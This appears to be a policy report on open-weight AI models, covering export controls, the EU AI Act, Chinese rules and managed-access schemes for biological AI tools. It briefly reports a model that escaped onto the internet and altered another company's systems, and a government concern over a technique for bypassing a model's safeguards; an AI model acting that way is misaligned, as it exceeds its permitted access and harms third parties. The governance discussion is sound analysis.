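*Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are not the most likely to misuse them. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

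Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. It hardly matters whether such a model is open, because a government could train it in secret and give it only to the army. He proposes ending sales of powerful chips to China, cracking down on large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

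Huang and Amodei both oppose a ban. Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses, and that governments should deal with distillation through targeted laws and contracts. He disputes the letter's claims about safety and doubts that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Their policies also suit their businesses. The table lists what the main participants stand to gain.

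| Participant | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposes blanket restrictions on open models | Cheap models can increase demand for its chips; limits on exports to China reduce its sales |
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban; wants limits on chips and distillation, and tests for capable models | Slower Chinese competitors and fewer cheap imitations of its models |
| Microsoft and Dell | Signed the letter | Sell the computing that open models need |
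| Meta and Mistral | Signed the letter | Publish open-weight models and sell related services |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Signed the letter | Invest in start-ups, which can build on models they did not pay to train |
| Amazon | Promotes Ergo as an American open-weight model | Sells computing for Ergo, but also sells Anthropic's closed models |

These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't refute them. Amodei rejected a ban that he admitted would shield his company from competition, which is some evidence of sincerity. But the measures he supports would also help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese rivals. Huang's defence of open models matches Nvidia's interests at every point, so it is harder to tell what he would think if open models hurt Nvidia.

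The dispute continued into the autumn. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Huang and other executives challenged Amodei about his public warnings at a lunch on 29 September. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. By then Huang was arguing against new AI laws, while Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted more regulation and slower development.

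### Concentration of power

Both sides say they want to prevent too few people from holding too much power. In a second statement on 27 July, Nvidia and its supporters warned that blanket restrictions could concentrate power in "a few closed providers". Amodei is more worried about authoritarian governments holding power. A policy could reduce one danger and increase the other, for example by keeping a capability from a hostile state but leaving it with three American companies.

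The June order against Anthropic supports part of Nvidia's case. A government cut off users around the world by giving one instruction to one company. It could not have done this if those users had their own copies of the model weights.

Releasing models openly spreads control over them more than it spreads the resources needed to make or run them. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and many cannot afford the processors to run one. Even if everyone used open models, chipmakers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Amazon would still have a great deal of power.

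Amodei's fear has less direct evidence behind it, since no government has yet gained permanent military superiority through AI. His claim that China can't overtake the United States without American chips is also a forecast. Chinese AI founders acknowledge a shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that this shortage has left China about two years behind, but Chinese chips may improve.

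### Countries that depend on others' open releases

Most countries have no company that can train a leading model, so many of their governments want AI sovereignty, or independence from foreign providers. In April 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that countries increasingly saw open-weight models as the most practical way to avoid dependence on one supplier (CNAS, 2026). It also argued that sovereignty should mean continuity in a crisis.

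Open models can create a different kind of dependence. Lawfare compares them to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold abroad two decades ago. Ethiopia came to rely on that equipment and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. A free model could lead a country to buy the chips and services that work best with it. The comparison is a useful warning, but a model is easier to replace than a national telephone network.

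On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and countries that rely on Chinese models had to consider losing access to future releases. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS that month, treats the proposal as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights and considers what it means for AI sovereignty. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, although it isn't doing so now.

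Reuters had earlier reported that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that the most powerful Chinese models will no longer be free to download. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft controls appeared.

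The draft does not cover access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If China adopted it as written, foreigners could still send requests to a model in China but might not be able to download the newest weights. Without the weights, they would lose the independence that had made open models attractive.

If open releases stopped, a government that has stored Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep running it for years. The stored model would gradually fall behind newer ones, so governments that rely on open releases depend on them mainly for future improvements.

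American companies can also stop releasing open models. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* suggested that countries that would have adapted Llama or Qwen might train their own models instead. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea already had such projects. Meta published Muse Spark Open six months later, but a ministry planning a ten-year project could hardly have relied on that release.

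A laboratory that wants governments to rely on its open models can reduce this uncertainty by promising to give notice before it stops publishing them. It can also publish the training data and recipes, as the Apertus team does. If the laboratory stopped releasing models, another institution could then train a successor, provided it could pay for the computing.

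## Checking what the law allows

A laboratory also has to check whether its chosen release policy is legal. An American laboratory must mainly consider US export controls, and one that offers a model in Europe or China must follow the rules there too. American and European rules can place more duties on an academic-only release than on an open one, even though the academic-only release sounds more cautious.

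### Why US export controls exempt published material

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technical information under the Export Administration Regulations. Many items covered by these regulations don't need a licence. Whether one is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

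Published material is generally outside the regulations. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), treats unclassified technology or software as published if it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One listed way to publish is "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". Material can be sold and still count as published, as long as anyone who wants to can buy it. This is the text as of 13 August 2026. BIS amended the same part of the regulations in November, so a laboratory should check the current version.

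Under the section's two exceptions, some published encryption software remains controlled, as do files ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame. The government has therefore been willing to control files that are already public, and it could try to write a similar exception for dangerous model weights, although the August text doesn't contain one.

### Whether an academic-only release counts as published

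To qualify for the exemption, a laboratory must make the files available to the public and let recipients pass them on. An academic-only download usually meets neither condition.

| Arrangement | Can anyone get the weights? | May recipients pass them on? | Probably "published"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, under Apache 2.0 | Yes, after accepting the use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public download, non-commercial licence that permits sharing | Yes | Yes, but not commercially | Unclear |
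| Public download, licence that forbids sharing | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | No, only approved applicants | Only within their organisation | No |
| Hosted model | No | Users have no weights to pass on | No |

The last column applies the regulation's wording and is not an official ruling. A laboratory with a doubtful case can ask BIS for advice.

The regulation also allows some sharing before publication. A scientist may send a manuscript, data set or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the scientist intends to make the material public if it is accepted for publication or presentation. A laboratory that intended to keep a model's weights academic-only could therefore not rely on this provision. One that gave academics the weights shortly before publishing them might be able to, although weights are not on the provision's list of examples.

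An unpublished release can be legal. The list of controlled items no longer has an entry for model weights, so a laboratory can probably send them to most foreign universities without a licence. It still has to check for embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and weapons-related uses, and BIS can require a licence for a particular model by writing to the developer.

### Foreign students and staff

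Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

A research group at a university in Boston might include an American student, an Indian student with permanent residence and a Chinese student on a visa. If exporting a model's weights to China required a licence, the American and Indian students could use the weights without one, but the university would need a licence before giving them to the Chinese student. If the weights were published, all three could use them. Academic-only access may therefore require universities to treat members of the same research group differently.

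Universities often avoid such licences through a separate exemption for fundamental research, in § 734.8. It covers research results that scientists intend to publish, as long as they have not accepted certain restrictions on publication. It does not cover controlled material supplied for the research. The group could publish its findings about a restricted model, but the exemption would not allow the Chinese student to handle weights that needed a licence. The findings could also lose the exemption if the laboratory's academic licence demanded a veto over publications.

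### The 2024 advice and the diffusion rule

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict the wide availability of open weights for the time being. It recommended collecting evidence about their risks and acting if that evidence became strong enough.

The Biden administration followed this advice for open models but tried to control some closed ones. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. The second exemption reflected marginal-risk reasoning, because requiring a licence for a model would achieve little if foreigners could download a better one.

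*The Open-Weight Paradox* objected that the rule's exclusion left most open-source AI outside export control. An article in Just Security opposed extending controls to open models, arguing that the controls would leak and could disrupt innovation and reduce American influence. It preferred deciding how to release each model based on its risks.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists category 4E091 among the provisions removed.

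The November rule also limits remote computing. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This could affect a laboratory that gives outsiders remote access to its machines, but it does not restrict publishing model weights.

### The June 2026 executive order

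President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most capable models before release. The government could have access for up to 30 days before a developer gave the model to other "trusted partners". A company planning a defender-first window would therefore need to allow for a government review before the window opened.

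The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute. Export control law soon gave the administration another way to restrict a model.

The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might review exempt models later if their capabilities jumped. Without the text, a laboratory can't tell how large a jump would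 end the exemption, or whether a model counts as open before its weights are public.

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two Anthropic models

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a directive from the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July.

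Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular leading AI model. The law firm warns that businesses could face the same problem indirectly if their own software sends a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not check its account against the government's letter, which gave no specific details of the concern.

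It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights stay on the provider's machines. Even if access is not an export, the model's answers might be. Another article in Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that is itself export-controlled, whether or not the weights are controlled. A host sends those answers to its users, while someone who has downloaded the weights generates them on their own computer.

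Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of the general launch it had planned. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report that the administration approved the wider release in July. The think tank concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use such power to punish critics or favour friendly companies.

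The evidence for this conclusion is strong for the largest American developers of closed models. It is much weaker for universities and companies that publish modest open models, since no similar directive against them is known.

### What the directive implies for published weights

The directive worked within hours because Anthropic hosted both models. If the weights had been published, the company could not have disabled copies of them, and the export rules would not have covered them. A government that wants to keep a model from foreigners therefore has to act before its weights are published.

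It is uncertain whether BIS could do this with a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. The export rules cover weights on a laboratory's own machines because those weights are not yet published. But the rules do not require permission before publishing, and no court has ruled on an order to keep model weights private.

Exempting open models from review is hard to justify if the aim is to catch dangerous models in time. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet through a configuration error during a security test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to publish the next version openly was no reason to test it less.

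A common objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. A reviewer could also test what the model does without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail a review and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who expects such a ban to stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad download the files anyway. Both are partly right. A ban, like the takedown demands that NTIA considered, would probably work best against very large models, which usually need a data centre, and least well against foreign governments with their own processors. MacCarthy acknowledges that US law cannot easily reach facilities abroad, and hopes for cooperation with China.

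### Whether model weights are protected speech

A ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block material before it is published.

The argument that weights are speech builds on disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Supporters of open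 weights can argue that researchers likewise publish weights to communicate scientific results.

One reply is that people can read source code but not the billions of numbers in a weights file. Training produced those numbers, and most recipients want to run the model, not learn what its developer thinks. Even if the law protected weights as speech, restricting their release might still be lawful. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government could make a similar argument for banning a model that helps people build weapons.

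*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, where it required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film was not legally protected. A similar system for weights would give a laboratory reasons for a decision that it could challenge, which Anthropic lacked in June.

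The speech argument therefore gives governments a reason to write narrow laws that provide prompt access to a court, but a laboratory can't rely on it to defeat every restriction. A scientific paper about the model would have a much stronger claim to protection than the model's weights.

### The European Union's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, when developers offer them in the EU. Developers normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules also apply to developers based outside the EU, who must appoint a representative in the EU as well.

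The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from supplying the two kinds of documentation and appointing a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must license the model so that people can use, change and redistribute it.

A non-commercial licence does not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also rule out research-only licences, bans on redistribution, limits that apply above a certain number of users, and requirements to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. By that standard, the hosting clauses of Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo would probably disqualify both models. Apache 2.0 would qualify if the developer did not charge for access to the model. Under the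 guidelines, a developer can include some proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses without losing the exemption.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can try to show otherwise. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it gives the weights away, although protection against theft matters less once the weights are public.

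The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that shared an experimental model only with other researchers might qualify for this exemption despite the model's restrictive licence. A company that gave academics free access while selling the same model to businesses would struggle to argue that research was its sole purpose. Many specialised scientific models, such as those that only predict protein structures, are not general-purpose models under the Commission's guidelines, so they do not need this exemption.

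A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, meaning complete products built with a model, but not those for prohibited or high-risk uses. A hospital that builds a high-risk diagnostic tool from an Apache-licensed model must therefore follow the rules for that tool even if it releases the tool as open source.

### China's rules after Xi's speech

China's government has encouraged openness in AI without promising to permit every release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi then went on to the need for security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security and control, though it clearly has the power to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights.

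China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers that offer services to the public in China to control illegal content, and some must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to universities and companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory that runs a model internally has fewer duties than a company that hosts the same model for the public.

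In October, China proposed export controls that would cover weights but not API access. This is roughly the reverse of the American system, which exempts published weights but in June stopped people from using a hosted service. A Chinese laboratory planning an open release would have to check whether the proposal had become law.

Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open models, because the government already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for restrictions. That reason has grown stronger since he wrote in August, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

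## Deciding who qualifies, and who is left out

Once a laboratory knows it may lawfully restrict a release, it has to decide whom to admit. It must set criteria for applicants, write a licence, check what applicants claim, and choose between handing over files and offering hosted use. Afterwards it has to keep records, withdraw access from people who break the terms, and periodically reconsider the restriction. Some of the most detailed proposals concern biological models, because biologists already vet people who order DNA or ask for patients' genetic data.

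### Choosing the test

An affiliation test selects applicants by where they work, which is usually easy to check from an email address and a staff page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme of this kind that will give 100,000 researchers at selected academic institutions free use of the company's leading models. Students cannot apply themselves but can join if a researcher invites them, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Affiliation suits this programme because OpenAI is giving away a limited number of places, and most people it leaves out can still buy access. It is a weaker test when the aim of restricting access is to prevent harm.

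A laboratory using a purpose test looks at what the applicant intends to do. In May 2026 OpenAI extended access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). A purpose test can admit a company scientist or an independent researcher with a good project, but applicants can lie about their plans.

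An identity check, such as a passport check or a video call, deters people who do not want to be traced and lets the laboratory compare names with sanctions lists, but the laboratory cannot learn someone's intentions from their name. The laboratory can also examine an organisation's safety record, including past violations and how it supervises staff. This is the most direct evidence of how carefully the organisation will handle a model, but new organisations have no record and small ones have few formal procedures to show.

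### The four risk levels in NTI's framework

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a scheme that combines these tests and adds more as the danger rises. Carter and Butchello drew up the scheme, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It sorts biological AI tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm.

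| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
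| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens and from new experiments on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Three features can move a tool to a higher level: training on new experimental data that is not public, producing working designs very unlike anything in nature, and applying to a wide range of organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full risk assessment with biosecurity experts but recognise that many developers cannot get one.

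To count as an identifiable, legitimate user, an applicant needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. The applicant can show this link with an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the laboratory's staff do not recognise the institution, they can look for its website.

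If applicants must also have a reason to use the tool, staff check their identity more strictly, such as through a call or a government-issued document. Staff then look for evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. They can accept a reasonable explanation here too. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, the applicant should complete it.

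For the downloads with the highest risk, staff also check the project. They can read the grant documents, confirm that the institution supports or oversees the work, and contact someone else there who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order are stricter still, and often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer when a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. The stricter check seems reasonable because these companies supply physical material, while a model supplies only a design.

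AlphaFold 3 resembles NTI's examples of level 1 tools, which anyone could download under the framework, so the framework gives no safety reason for the model's academic-only terms. Evo 2 is closer to level 2, for which Carter and Butchello would want at least an email and affiliation check, but anyone can download it. Their levels depend on what a tool can do, so a laboratory should separately consider what people can already get.

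### Why hosted use allows looser checks

From level 2 upwards, a hosted user only has to meet the standard for downloads one level lower, because the host keeps control of the model and can correct a mistake. For example, the host could ask for more information from a user who sends far more requests than others, or who asks a general-purpose tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen.

Hosting can also let more people use a tool. Biologists who lack the processors or programming skill to run a downloaded model may be able to use it through a website.

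The looser checks are safe only if the monitoring works, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of the methods are underdeveloped. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) are more pessimistic about screening what a model produces. Software can compare a new sequence with known pathogens, but it misses designs that resemble none of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether a new protein would be harmful. The host of a level 4 tool should therefore test its monitoring on realistic attempts at misuse before it relaxes its entry checks.

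Some legitimate work, including peer review and attempts to reproduce a result, needs the full model. Carter and Butchello would accept these as valid reasons for access whenever possible. A laboratory reluctant to send out the weights can let reviewers and researchers work with them in a secure research environment, like those used for patient records.

### Licences, records and review dates

Carter and Butchello match the licence to the tool's risk level. A level 1 tool can have an ordinary open-source licence. At level 2, recipients may share the tool only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, they may not share it at all, and the laboratory might require a signature instead of a click on a web page. Either limit on sharing would probably take the weights outside the US export exemption for published material, so the laboratory has to plan its licence and export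 checks together.

The licence should also forbid removing safeguards, list the permitted uses, and state what the laboratory logs and why it might end access. A log is most useful if it links each request to a person and an approved purpose, because a request that is normal for one project may be suspicious for another. The laboratory can use its records of refusals both to estimate lost research and to check whether its rule was fair.

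If someone with a downloaded copy breaks the terms, the laboratory can only demand that they delete the files and, if they refuse, take them to court.

A review date keeps a restriction from staying in place after it no longer serves its purpose. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so if a laboratory reviewed its restriction on a hacking model only once a year, the restriction could remain for months after it had stopped protecting anyone.

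### What NTI's case studies found

Carter and Butchello studied six unnamed organisations that had introduced or considered managed access. The smaller ones worried about the cost. One had built a tool that disguises dangerous DNA sequences to test whether DNA companies' screening catches them. It was considering several levels of access and expected to spend staff time on every applicant and money on lawyers. A small foundation that shares biological data had avoided formal checks because it mostly worked with people it already knew. This saves money but would make it hard for newcomers to get access.

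Two US national laboratories had the computers and staff they needed. One lets outsiders use its most sensitive system only on site and under direct supervision. The other has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. It runs the model for government agencies and then briefs them on the results. Few journals will publish research based on that model, because they usually require authors to share their tools.

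Several organisations judged the risk of their tools case by case, with little guidance. Each also had to work out its own licence terms, so they wanted standard licences.

Academic careers are another obstacle. In the blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees warns that these committees reward public code and weights, and that most would give less credit for a managed release. A university group also has to keep a hosted service running for years, often after the student who built it has left. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for hosting and for shared platforms that vet users for many developers. That would reduce the cost, but universities would still have to change what they reward.

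### Institutions that vouch for their members

Feldman and colleagues would have the applicant's own institution do much of the vetting. They borrow the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify its customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments.

A researcher would apply through their institution, which would confirm their identity, role and proposed use, and then vouch for them to the model's host. The host would keep a list of institutions it trusts, which could include companies and hospital research centres as well as universities. It would also refuse anyone on a government sanctions list or with a conviction for a biological weapons offence.

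The host would then screen the model's outputs and look for patterns in each person's use over time. Suppose a user generates sequences that resemble influenza proteins. If they are developing an influenza vaccine, a reviewer would let the work continue. If they had said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, the mismatch would lead to a closer investigation. A person would have to review each case before the host suspended anyone.

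An institution usually knows its staff better than an AI company does. It would also have a reason to be careful, because a host could cut off an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who caused trouble. But the same threat could make it too careful, since a university gains little by sponsoring a harmless outsider and could lose access for all its scientists if the person turned out to be harmful. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but it could equally reflect cautious lawyers or a lack of staff.

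They also want hosts to share lists of people they have removed, so that a banned user can't simply move to another service. This would make bans more effective, but also make mistakes more harmful. A scientist wrongly accused by one company could lose access to every major tool.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of control for newly created data about viruses. The level depends on what an AI model could learn from the data.

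| Biosecurity Data Level | What a model could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None, though the provider may monitor use |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on the amount a user can take |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive or avoid detection | Accreditation of the user's identity |
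| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening before access, with the strictest technical controls |

Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal differs from the other two mainly in who would be in charge. NTI's framework and Know Your Scientist can both work voluntarily, with developers and hosts making the decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. They argue that funders are too close to the scientists they support to judge the risks objectively. Their proposal would also give researchers a guaranteed deadline for decisions and an appeal to a neutral body.

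### How OpenAI vets users of GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind helps scientists interpret biological data, review research and plan experiments. OpenAI released it to businesses first, almost the reverse of an academic-only model. In April, OpenAI opened it to approved business customers in the United States, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among its users. In September, OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide. A plan for academic laboratories followed in October, according to *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

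OpenAI considers whether an organisation does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has good safety oversight, and controls who uses the model. More specifically, OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview period, required an organisation to have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. Whoever submitted the form also had to show government identification.

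OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access that were in place by November. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and analysing data. Research covers more advanced biology and includes a newer model, and an organisation with Discovery access needs further approval for Research access. OpenAI monitors Discovery users, whom it has vetted less, more strictly than Research users, much as Carter and Butchello recommend.

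An authorised member of an organisation applies by verifying the organisation and describing the research and intended use. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access, and the organisation then chooses which staff may use the model. At a US university without its own enterprise agreement, the head of a laboratory applies for that laboratory. One group's approval does not cover everyone else with an email address at the same university. Approved organisations may use the model only for their own internal work, so they cannot offer it to outsiders through a product.

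OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists who use its general models, and its terms show how a licence can deal with misuse by approved users. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend a customer "in its sole discretion", which lets it act quickly in an emergency but gives the customer little protection against a mistaken suspension.

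### Harmless people who fail an affiliation rule

A strict academic-only rule can exclude independent researchers and company scientists, as well as a doctor who treats patients with a rare disease but has no university post.

People at poorer or little-known institutions may meet the formal criteria for access and still not get it. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions over newer ones and those in the Global South. Some of the signals that Feldman and colleagues suggest, such as a biosafety committee or US federal research funding, could favour the same institutions. GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is open only to laboratories at US universities. A laboratory in Ghana would have to apply as an organisation with a business agreement, even if it did the same research.

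Others may choose not to apply. Someone Carter and Butchello consulted warned that some scientists fear funding cuts or intimidation if they reveal their research interests. Scientists abroad may also distrust a platform run by the US government.

It is hard to say how many harmless people such rules exclude. Carter and Butchello report no approval rates, refusal rates or waiting times, and neither do OpenAI's launch announcement and help page for GPT-Rosalind. Few figures on waiting times are available. Google's target for AlphaFold 3 is two to three working days. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. A laboratory could easily fill part of this gap by publishing its own figures by country and type of employer.

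### Dangerous people who pass it

An affiliation check cannot detect a scientist who means harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a respected employer, a long publication record and an approved reason to work with the bacterium, and would probably have passed even NTI's level 4 checks.

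Well-meaning staff can be unsafe too, for instance if they share a password or leave files on a poorly protected computer. OpenAI's requirements for controls inside an organisation are meant to prevent such lapses, which checking the employer's name cannot do.

Affiliation may still be useful if dangerous people are less likely to have it. Suppose 10,000 people want a tool and ten of them mean harm. If 60 per cent of the harmless applicants have a university post but only two of the ten dangerous ones do, an affiliation rule keeps out eight dangerous people and 3,996 harmless ones. Excluding about 500 harmless people for each dangerous one might be worthwhile for a tool that could help start a pandemic, but clearly not for one that predicts whether two proteins interact.

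If staff reviewed everyone the rule rejected, and admitted three-quarters of the harmless people and two of the eight dangerous ones, the laboratory would admit 2,997 more harmless people and two more dangerous ones. It would still exclude 999 harmless people and six dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, but a laboratory that adds individual review has to make the same trade-off between admitting more harmless people and keeping dangerous ones out.

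### Ways to make a restriction fairer

Hosted use helps the most people, provided they can apply, because the laboratory can admit them on weaker evidence. GPT-Rosalind is hosted, but only organisations and academic laboratories can apply, so a researcher who works alone has no obvious way to get access.

Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher by applying on the researcher's behalf, vetting them and taking responsibility for supervising the work. A laboratory could also accept sponsors such as scientific societies and patients' groups, so that outsiders don't have to depend on a university's goodwill.

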